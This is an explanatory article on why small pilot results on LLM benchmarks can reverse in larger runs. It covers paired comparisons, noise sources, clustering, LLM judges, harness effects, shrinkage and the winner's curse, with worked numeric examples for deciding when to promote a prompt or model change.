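# Why small pilot results on LLM benchmarks can reverse at larger sizes, and how much evidence a model or prompt change needs before promotion

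## What does a benchmark score estimate, and what can a pilot show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure an AI system, usually a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. Each question or task is called an item, and a grader scores each item separately, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 items that human annotators checked. Each one is a reported problem from a real software project. The system writes a code change and earns the point only if the project's failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. Accuracy is the average item score, so a system that solves 350 of the 500 items has an accuracy of 70%.

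Leaderboards rank whole models by such averages. Development teams also use them for a smaller and more frequent decision, whether to keep a change. Suppose a team's product runs on one prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every request) and someone writes a new one. The current prompt is the incumbent, the new one is the candidate, and promotion is the decision to replace the incumbent with the candidate. The same terms apply when the change is a different model or a redesigned agent (an LLM that works through a task in many steps with tools). Before a full comparison, the team usually runs a pilot, a first test on perhaps 20 to 100 items.

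Suppose a team compares an incumbent prompt with a candidate on a pilot of 50 items. The incumbent gets 35 right (70%) and the candidate gets 39 (78%), a measured gain of 8 points. The team then runs both prompts on 500 new items of the same kind, without changing the prompts, the model or the grader. This time the incumbent gets 350 right (70%) and the candidate gets 346 (69.2%), a measured loss of 0.8 points.

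### Why teams start small

Teams start with small pilots mostly because full benchmark runs are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of running one agent through one benchmark once. For GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the cost ranged from about $8 to $2,829, depending on the model and the agent's design. For a 50-item version of SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from $4 to $1,600. At the top rate, running all 500 items would cost about $16,000 per candidate. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* recommends the 50-item version for quick development, and that version needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB. A team can try twenty prompts on 50 items in about the time two full runs would take.

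Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because changes to a system early in development tend to have large effects, which are visible in a small sample. It adds that more mature agents may need larger sets. On HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, Hugging Face reports that researchers cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. That result may not apply to prompt revisions, because the ranked models varied widely in ability and a prompt and its revision are likely to be much closer together. For agents, the reductions that preserved rankings were also far smaller, a factor of 2 to 3.5.

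### These items, or all items like them

A score of 70% is exact for the items the system answered, but only an estimate of how it would do on other items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the included questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the choice of items adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

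Sometimes only the included items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the learner needs to know only those questions. In that case, Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the gap between two models on exactly these items is a fixed quantity, and there is no hypothesis to test. A team choosing a prompt is almost never in that position, because it wants to know how the candidate will handle next month's requests, and the 50 pilot items stand in for them.

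The usual approach, from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), treats benchmark items as random draws from a very large, unseen population of possible items. The true accuracy is the average score over that population, and the true gain is the candidate's average minus the incumbent's. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, uses the same approach to put error bars on its scores.

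Treating benchmark items as a random draw is an idealisation. The SWE-bench issues were not drawn at random from all possible software problems, and the items in the 50-item version were chosen to match the full set in difficulty and pass rates. Scores on such a subset may be closer to full-benchmark scores than scores on 50 random items would be, at least for systems similar to those used to choose the items. No formula covers the case where next month's requests differ in kind from the benchmark. The random-draw assumption does let us estimate how much a score varies by chance with the choice of items, and on a small pilot that variation is already large enough to matter.

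### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For items scored right or wrong it depends only on the true accuracy p and the number of items N:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

A single item scored 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent items has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the square root of that is the standard error of the accuracy. In practice, evaluators substitute the measured accuracy for p. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, with 50 items and about 2.0 points with 500. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, using ten times the items cuts it by a factor of about three, and halving it takes four times the items.

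The common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the incumbent that means roughly 70 plus or minus 13 points after the pilot, so anything from 57% to 83%, and 70 plus or minus 4 after the larger run. (The factor 1.96 assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, an assumption that gets shaky on a few dozen items.)

Wang gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If each sampled question has an even chance of being one the first model can answer, its score typically varies by 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. This is true even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Real models often don't, which adds a second kind of noise.

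### Running both prompts on the same items

So far the two prompts might as well have sat different exams. If the team had run the incumbent on one set of 50 items and the candidate on another, the errors of the two scores would combine, and the standard error of the gain would be about 8.7 points. Part of that error comes from one set happening to be easier than the other. A paired comparison removes that part by running both prompts on the same items and analysing the differences item by item. The invented pilot looks like this:

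| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| **Total** | 39 | 11 | 50 |

The two prompts agree on 40 of the 50 items, with 32 that both get right and 8 that both get wrong. On the other ten, the discordant items, one prompt is right and the other is wrong. The candidate fixed seven of the incumbent's failures and broke three of its successes. Its gain is the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by the total number of items, which is (7 − 3)/50, or 8 percentage points.

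Only the discordant items are evidence about which prompt is better. An item that both prompts solve raises both scores equally, and an item that both fail raises neither. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, therefore ignores the agreements. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare models on pairs of sentences. The agreements still affect the size of the gain, since a surplus of four fixes is 8 points in 50 items and 0.8 points in 500. But this pilot's evidence about which prompt is better comes from ten items, and if two of the seven fixes had gone the other way, the measured gain would have been zero.

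The standard error of the gain follows from the same table. Give each item a difference of +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 for an agreement. The average of these differences is the gain, g. Their squares are 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the discordance rate, d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

variance of the per-item difference = d − g²

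SE of the gain = √( (d − g²) / N )

Gains are usually small, so g² barely affects the standard error, which depends mostly on d and the number of items. With 20% discordant items, the standard error of the gain is about 6.3 points at 50 items and 2.0 at 500. Subtracting the square of the pilot's 8-point gain only lowers the first figure to 6.2. With separate exams of 50 items, the standard error would be 8.7 points, and matching 6.2 would take about twice as many items. Using the same items for both systems reduces the error only if the systems tend to miss the same ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the item scores of leading models, and the correlation in the table above is 0.5.

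A discordance rate of 20% is a fair default for two different models. Wang compared very large numbers of model pairs across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 70% accuracy that is 0.21. A change to a single system can change the outcome on far fewer items, or on just as many. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, counted discordant items for several changes to a system that answers questions about long videos. Changing which eight frames the model saw gave rates of 17.5% to 27.5% on 200 items. Adding text at the end of the prompt, such as a transcript of the soundtrack, gave only 2.5% to 7.5%. But when Lin ran 900 items, a transcript placed after the question changed the outcome on about 10% of them, and the same transcript placed before the question did so on about 17%.

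So the precision of a pilot depends on the change being tested as well as the number of items. At 5% discordance, the standard error on 50 items falls to about 3.2 points, though the whole comparison then depends on the two or three items where the results differ. A team can't know the discordance rate in advance, but a pilot gives at least a rough estimate of it.

### What p-values and intervals mean

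If neither prompt is truly better, each discordant item is like a fair coin toss between a fix and a break. Ten tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, 34% of the time, so the p-value is 0.34. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming there is no true difference and the test's other assumptions hold.

A small sample can give stronger evidence when the effect is large. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a hypothetical comparison on 20 items with eight fixes and one break. The gain is 35 points, and the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.04. Anthropic's advice about 20 to 50 tasks is meant for effects of this size, not for an 8-point gain from a reworded prompt.

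*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways of misreading these numbers. The most common is to take a p-value of 0.34 as a 34% chance that the prompts are equally good, or that luck alone produced the gain. The p-value is calculated by assuming the prompts are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are. It is just as wrong to conclude that there is no difference because the p-value is above 0.05, the customary cut-off, since a pilot of 50 items can easily miss a real difference. The cut-off is also arbitrary. Kotawala compares two models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which score 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items of the HellaSwag benchmark. On the same data, two standard versions of McNemar's test give p-values on either side of the cut-off, 0.049 and 0.054.

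A 95% interval is usually more informative because it is in points of accuracy. The pilot's interval runs from about −4 to +20 points, which is the range of true gains reasonably compatible with the data. If the pilot were repeated many times and the assumptions were sound, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gain. That doesn't mean this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it, or that 95% of repeat pilots would give an estimate inside it. A repeat has its own chance error, and Greenland and colleagues put the chance that the estimate from a second study of the same size falls inside the first study's interval at 83% under ideal conditions. The −0.8 points from the 500 new items is well inside the pilot's interval, so the two runs don't contradict each other even though their signs differ.

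A comparison of two systems has to use the interval for the difference between their scores. It is a mistake to declare a tie because their separate intervals overlap. If two systems score 70% and 75% on the same 500 items, their intervals are about 66 to 74 and 71 to 79, which overlap. But if 20% of the items are discordant, meaning only one system gets them right, the interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 9 points and excludes zero.

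### Items for choosing and items for checking

All of these calculations assume that nobody selected the result because it looked good. Greenland and colleagues count this among the assumptions behind every p-value, and a team violates it by trying twenty prompts on the same 50 items and reporting the best one. The remedy is to divide the items into a selection set and a held-out set. The team uses the selection set to decide which changes to keep, and this set includes any items the team reads while rewriting the prompt. The held-out items play no part in those decisions. If the team starts choosing between candidates by their held-out scores, those items become part of the selection set.

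Lin reports on a new method of picking frames that was developed on the first 200 items of a 900-item video benchmark. On those items, the method plus a transcript scored 6.5 points above evenly spaced frames without a transcript. On the other 700 items the gain was 0.3 points, so the first figure overstated the gain by 6.2 points. Tuning to the first 200 items may have caused some of the difference, and sampling error could account for much of it, but without the other 700 items, 6.5 points would have been the only estimate. Many benchmarks don't come with such a check. Of 17 agent benchmarks in an earlier review that Hugging Face cites, seven had no held-out set, so a team that develops on one of those has to set items aside before its first pilot.

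## Where does the noise come from, and which part shrinks with more items?

If a team runs the incumbent prompt twice on the same 50 items, the prompt may get 35 right the first time and 33 the second. If the team then runs it on 50 different items, the score changes again, partly because some sets of items are easier than others. The standard errors calculated so far include both the variation between runs and the variation between sets of items. Each needs a different remedy, so a team with a few hundred runs available needs to know which is larger.

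Wang calls them prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise exists because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Data noise comes from having drawn these items and not others. If A is the score on item x in run r, the total variance splits exactly in two:

Var[A] = Varₓ[ Eᵣ[A] ] + Eₓ[ Varᵣ[A] ]

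total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Eᵣ[A] is the item's solve rate, meaning its average score over infinitely many runs. The data variance measures how much solve rates differ between items. The prediction variance is the run-to-run variance on a single item, averaged over all items. An item with solve rate u has a run-to-run variance of u(1 − u), which is largest when u is 50% and zero when the model always solves or always fails the item.

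Two models can both score 70%, with a variance of 0.21, for different reasons. If one always solves the same 70% of items and never solves the rest, its variance is all data variance. If the other has a 70% chance of solving each item, its variance is all prediction variance. Distinguishing between them takes more than a single run of each.

In a paired comparison, the data variance is the variance across items of the difference between the two systems' solve rates. Taking the difference removes the difficulty that both systems share, but not the prediction noise. The systems' random choices are independent, so their prediction variances add.

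### What Wang measured

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models using each model's score on every question. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each question about 1,000 times, enough to estimate its solve rate on that question precisely. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has only one attempt per task, so its results can show the total noise but not how much comes from the choice of tasks and how much from randomness in the model's answers.

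Because the paired variance is about p(1 − p), a gain has roughly the same standard error as one model's score. Wang explains this variance by assuming that two models have the same solve rate u on each item, and that the rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which clusters them near 0 and 1. All the paired noise is then prediction noise. Each model contributes u(1 − u), which averages p(1 − p)/2 under that distribution, so the two together give p(1 − p). The approximation is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing.

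Prediction noise was usually the larger part of the paired noise. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth when Wang compared two training runs that had started from the same saved model. The split depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

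Wang calculated how large a difference between two models must be to reach p = 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when accuracy is around 50%. Averaging here means running each model many times on each problem and using the average score.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
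| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Neither remedy does much alone. Pairing leaves the prediction noise in place, and averaging without pairing leaves the differences in difficulty.

### Repeat the same items or run new ones?

Take a paired comparison with a data variance of 0.05 and a prediction variance of 0.15. The total, 0.20, corresponds to the 20% discordance of the invented pilot. If a team runs each prompt K times on each of N items and averages the results, only the prediction part shrinks with K:

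SE of the gain = √( (0.05 + 0.15/K) / N )

| Items | Runs per item | Runs per prompt | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

Repeats help a lot, but using the same 500 runs on new items helps more. With only 50 items, no number of repeats can reduce the noise below 3.2 points. Unlimited repeats would tell the team exactly how often each prompt solves each of the 50 items, and so the exact gain on this set, but not whether items that suit the candidate are overrepresented in it.

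For a fixed number of runs, adding new items reduces the error more than repeating old ones whenever there is any data variance. With a budget of B runs per prompt, N is B/K and the squared standard error is (0.05K + 0.15)/B, which is smallest at K = 1. The size of the advantage depends on the split between data and prediction noise. In Wang's comparison of training runs, where the data part was a sixth of the prediction part, ten runs per item would give an error only about a tenth larger than one run on each of ten times as many items. The difference may be similarly small when comparing a prompt with a light revision of it. Repeats also make sense when a team has run out of items, or when writing and checking a new item costs far more than another run.

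Treating ten runs of 50 items as 500 independent results understates the error, which in this example comes out as 2.0 points instead of 3.6. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that correctly account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the naive ones. Each repeat also has to produce a new response. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had models grade the same answers several times, the service that passed on the requests at first returned a stored copy of an earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats. These copies would have made the graders look perfectly consistent.

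### Why the spread between runs is too small

Some teams repeat a whole evaluation and use the spread between runs as the error bar. That spread measures only prediction noise, because every run uses the same items. If those items happen to favour the candidate, they do so in every run, and the spread doesn't reflect that error.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran every combination of three models, two agent designs and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. One agent averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. For that accuracy and 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves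 a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks, compared with 1.0 point from the randomness of the runs. This is consistent with Wang's finding that prediction noise is usually larger, because that finding is about paired differences, where most of the variation in task difficulty cancels, and this is the score of a single agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement at the median spread between runs. The calculation uses only that spread, so it holds for these 500 tasks but is too optimistic for other tasks of the same kind. Wang makes the same objection to the published error bars of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reports that the differences between 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard are within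 the noise when the tasks are treated as a sample.

The spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate even of prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items, and the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate made by measuring the variation on each item and averaging over items.

### Why agents vary more than coin tosses

Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of an agent usually diverge within the first 1% of the record. In one pair, both runs wrote the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Both ran at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token. Rounding and how the hardware groups requests still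 cause small differences, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread between runs.

An agent's early mistake can make it fail many later checks in the same task, which makes its score vary more between runs. Suppose a task has 28 one-point checks and the agent has an even chance of passing each. If the checks were independent, the score's standard deviation would be about 2.6 points. If one early choice decided all of them, it would be 14. Real tasks fall in between. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one run of a 28-point task completed a stage in one application and then stalled, while another run earned no points. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent has more decisions to get wrong.

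Results on tasks scored right or wrong can also depart from the coin-toss (binomial) model. If an agent's general ability and a task's general difficulty imply a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts should all succeed about 3% of the time. If they all succeed or all fail much more often than that, the attempts are correlated, and they contain less information about the agent's ability than five independent ones would. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found such excess variation on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. Adding a parameter for it to a model of ability and difficulty markedly improved the fit. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard approach had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports the same result for repeated attempts to find known security flaws in software.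 One likely cause is that an agent knows some particular tools or programs unusually well or badly, which averages out over more tasks but not over repeated attempts at the same task.

### Items that share a source

Items can be correlated too. A reading test may ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If every cluster has m items, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

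design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if items in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the item differences. With 50 questions on ten passages and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The pilot's standard error rises from 6.3 points to about 11, as if the pilot had only 17 independent questions.

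Miller recommends the clustered standard error for such benchmarks. It estimates the effect from the results, without a separate value for ρ:

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters ( Σ over items in the cluster (dᵢ − g) )² )

For each item, dᵢ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, and g is the average gain. The formula adds up the deviations dᵢ − g within each cluster before squaring. The sum, and therefore the error, is large when the deviations mostly have the same sign and smaller when they are unrelated, because they partly cancel. With one item per cluster, the formula is the same as the ordinary one.

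Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so going from ten versions per template to a thousand would cut the error by less than 2%, and only new templates would help much. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per rule, the correlation within rules was around 0.90. The whole benchmark gave about as much information as 130 independent questions, and accounting for this widened its interval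 from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

Clustering is often much weaker than this. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found that scores on 40 tasks from two of them had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks. The two-project set gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. For neighbouring pairs of top models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, Kotawala found a median design effect of 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. A revised prompt that mainly helps with one subject, such as chemistry, would produce the same pattern.

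The clustered formula needs a fair number of clusters. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole projects, and with tasks from only two projects, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. Spreading the pilot over many sources from the start is safer.

### Judges

When no automatic test can check an answer, teams often have another LLM grade it. These LLM judges disagree, and part of their disagreement remains no matter how many items the team runs.

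To see why, write the score as a sum, as Anand does. It has an overall mean, an effect each for the system, the item and the judge, an effect for every combination of these, and a residual that changes from run to run. If two systems answer the same items and face the same judges, anything that doesn't involve the system cancels. A hard item or a strict judge lowers both scores equally. The error variance left in each system's average is

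σ²(system × item)/nᵢ + σ²(system × judge)/nⱼ + σ²(system × item × judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(residual)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repeat gradings. The gain is a difference between two such averages, so its variance is twice this. As nᵢ grows, every term goes to zero except σ²(system × judge)/nⱼ. That term is a judge's liking for one system over another that other judges don't share. With a single judge, the standard error of the gain can't fall below √(2σ²(system × judge)).

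Anand estimated these terms from 350,000 judgments by nine judges on a 0–5 scale. With one judge and unlimited items, the smallest detectable difference was 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the set of items. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was smaller, at 0.28 points. The smallest detectable difference depends heavily on the judges, and three of these nine were test cases, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. Anand also calculated the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. For one judge with unlimited items on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, this share was at most 0.60 when estimated from all nine judges and 0.80 when estimated from the six current models. On the other three sets, the limit estimated from those six was 0.83 to 0.93.

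These systems included 14 different models. Two versions of a prompt for the same model may share most of the features that influence a particular judge's verdicts, which would make the term smaller unless the revision changes something like length or formatting.

In a smaller experiment, asking the judge to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one raised the limit to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders. Repeated ratings from the same judge add little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one judge were worth between one and two independent ratings. Statistical corrections for a judge's errors need information from outside that judge. Evaluations rarely account for all of these sources of noise. According to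 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### A pilot with the wrong mix

Suppose a candidate prompt gains 10 points on easy items and loses 5 on hard ones. If 30% of the full benchmark is easy, the prompt lowers the overall score by 0.5 points. A pilot that is 60% easy will show a gain of 4 points on average. A team can get such a mix by taking the first 50 items in the file or the 50 that run fastest. Running more items with the same mix makes the team more certain of the wrong answer.

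On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that picking projects with equal probability and then tasks within them lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because small projects got more weight than in the full set. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of the bias. On MATH-500, Qiu sorted the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and each draw took all the problems from 12 of them. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the full-set score only 58% of the time. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, the intervals contained it 99% of the time.

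A question's subject can affect which system looks better as well as how high the scores are. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. If a team knows the topics and difficulty levels of the full set, it can choose pilot questions in the same proportions.

### Machines, time limits and harnesses

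An agent's score also depends on its harness (the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands) and on how much memory, processing power and time it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model, run in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. With no limits, the score was 6 points higher than with strict limits, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

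In Anthropic's tests, raising resources to three times the specified amount reduced crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory made new solutions possible. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages and ran out of memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed, but didn't measure, changes in pass rates with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings are known to match.

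Time limits can matter more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. With the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness. With 32 times the time, most of that gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5, so Terminus-2 was mostly slower rather than less capable. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing both memory and time limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by roughly 5 to 10%. Harnesses don't always differ so much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) compared three on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points with the same model, though one harness could use up to 40 times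 as many tokens per solved task as another.

The benchmark can change between a pilot and a larger run. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 points. Its maintainers now require new runs whenever the tasks or resources change. In version 4.0 they set a flat limit of eight hours per task, which leading models rarely reach.

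A team that compares a candidate's new score with an incumbent's score from last month therefore risks counting all of these changes as part of the gain. Running both prompts at the same time, on the same machines and the same version of the benchmark, removes most of the problem. The team still has to pick a time limit that matches how people will use the product, because a prompt that makes an agent check its work more carefully may lose with a ten-minute limit and win with a one-hour limit, regardless of the number of items.

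## Why do the best pilot results shrink or change sign in larger runs?

A pilot's best results tend to shrink in a larger run, even if the pilot uses well-mixed items, identical machines and a fair grader, because of chance error combined with the way teams react to it. The calculations below assume that chance errors follow a bell curve. They continue the running example, in which 20% of the items are discordant and the standard error of a gain is 6.3 points on 50 items and 2.0 points on 500.

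### Chance alone can flip the sign

Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points better than the incumbent. Its measured gain is 2 points plus a chance error, so the candidate appears to lose whenever the error is below −2 points. The probability of that is Φ(−2/SE), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. On 50 items it is Φ(−0.32), or 38%. On 500 items it is Φ(−1), or 16%. (A real 50-item pilot ends in an exact tie about 12% of the time. The bell curve has no ties and in effect counts half of them as losses.)

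The 2-point candidate has a 10% chance (62% times 16%) of winning its pilot and then losing a fresh 500-item run. For a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, the chance is 25%. The 2-point candidate is more likely to reverse in the other direction, with about a 32% chance that it loses the pilot but would win the larger run. Teams rarely see this reversal because they seldom run 500 items on a candidate that has just lost.

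Measured gains shrink on average in larger runs because teams follow up the good pilot results and drop the rest. If a team instead reran every pilot with 500 items, chance would raise measured gains about as often as it lowered them.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose the true gains of the changes a team tries average 0 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team pilots 1,000 of these changes on 50 items each. Chance adds a variance of 40 (6.3 squared) to the true variance of 9, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of √49, or 7 points.

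About 77 of the 1,000 pilots will show a gain of 10 points or more, although on average fewer than one of the 1,000 changes has a true gain that large. Nearly all of the 77 are ordinary changes that had lucky pilots. Their measured gains average about 13 points, and their true gains about 2.4. If the team runs all 77 again on new items, their average gain will fall towards 2.4, because the luck doesn't carry over to the new items. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high measurement to be followed by one nearer the average.

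The expected true gain behind a particular result is

expected true gain = μ + λ × (measured gain − μ)

λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where μ is the average true gain of such changes and τ is their standard deviation. The factor λ is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences. Statisticians call the calculation shrinkage, because it pulls each measurement towards the average.

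On 50 items, λ is 9/49, or 0.18, so a measured gain of 10 points implies an expected true gain of about 1.8. On 500 items, λ is 9/13, or 0.69, and the same 10 points implies about 6.9. After the 50-item pilot, the true gain still has a standard deviation of 2.7 points around 1.8. A fresh 500-item run adds a standard error of 2.0 points, for a combined standard deviation of 3.4. The probability that the new run measures a loss is therefore Φ(−1.8/3.4), or about 29%.

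Hull and Kolesár (2026) derive the formula from two assumptions in *Shrink Responsibly*, a guide to these methods for economists. The first is that the measured gain equals the true gain plus bell-curve noise with a known standard error. The second is that the true gains also follow a bell curve, with a mean and spread that don't depend on how precisely each gain is measured. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a team gave its most promising candidates larger pilots.

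The 29% depends on the bell curves, but the estimate of 1.8 points doesn't depend much on them. As long as the means and variances are right, no other straight-line rule for turning measured gains into estimates has a smaller average squared error.

With these numbers, shrinking the pilot results cuts their average squared error by 82%. The reduction is this large because 50-item pilots are very noisy. Hull and Kolesár's example estimates how much elementary schools raise test scores. In that example, shrinking kept about 81% of the estimated effect for the average school, compared with 18% of a pilot gain here, and reduced the squared error by 24%.

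The formula works on average but does badly on true outliers. According to a result in the same guide, the raw pilot gain is the better estimate for any change whose true gain is more than about 7.6 points from the mean. If a new prompt fixes a formatting bug that made the incumbent fail 15% of the items, the pilot would show a gain of about 15 points, but the formula would shrink it to 2.8. A team that knows it has fixed such a bug shouldn't use the mean and spread of ordinary rewordings to adjust the gain.

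The spread τ has to come from somewhere, and my 3 points is only an illustration.

A team can estimate the spread of true gains from its own records by taking the variance of past measured gains and subtracting the average squared standard error. If 30 past pilots have a standard deviation of 7 points and an average squared standard error of 40, the difference is 49 − 40 = 9, which gives a spread of 3 points. But a variance estimated from only 30 pilots has a standard error of about 13, so the true spread could be anywhere from 0 to about 6 points. Thirty past runs of 500 items would give a much more precise estimate. The records also have to include abandoned candidates, since leaving them out would distort both the average and the spread.

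### Choosing the best of several

Teams often pilot several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. If four candidates are equally good, each measured gain is the same true gain plus an error, so the winner is the candidate with the largest error.

The average size of that error follows from the bell curve. If K errors are independent, the largest is below z only when all K of them are, which has probability Φ(z)^K. The average of the largest, in standard errors, is then

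e(K) = ∫ z × K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The result is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.87 for twenty. Multiplying by the standard error gives the winner's curse, the upward bias in the score of whatever a team chose because its score was highest. With four candidates on 50 items, the winner looks about 6.5 points better than it is.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project tends to be worth less than its estimate.

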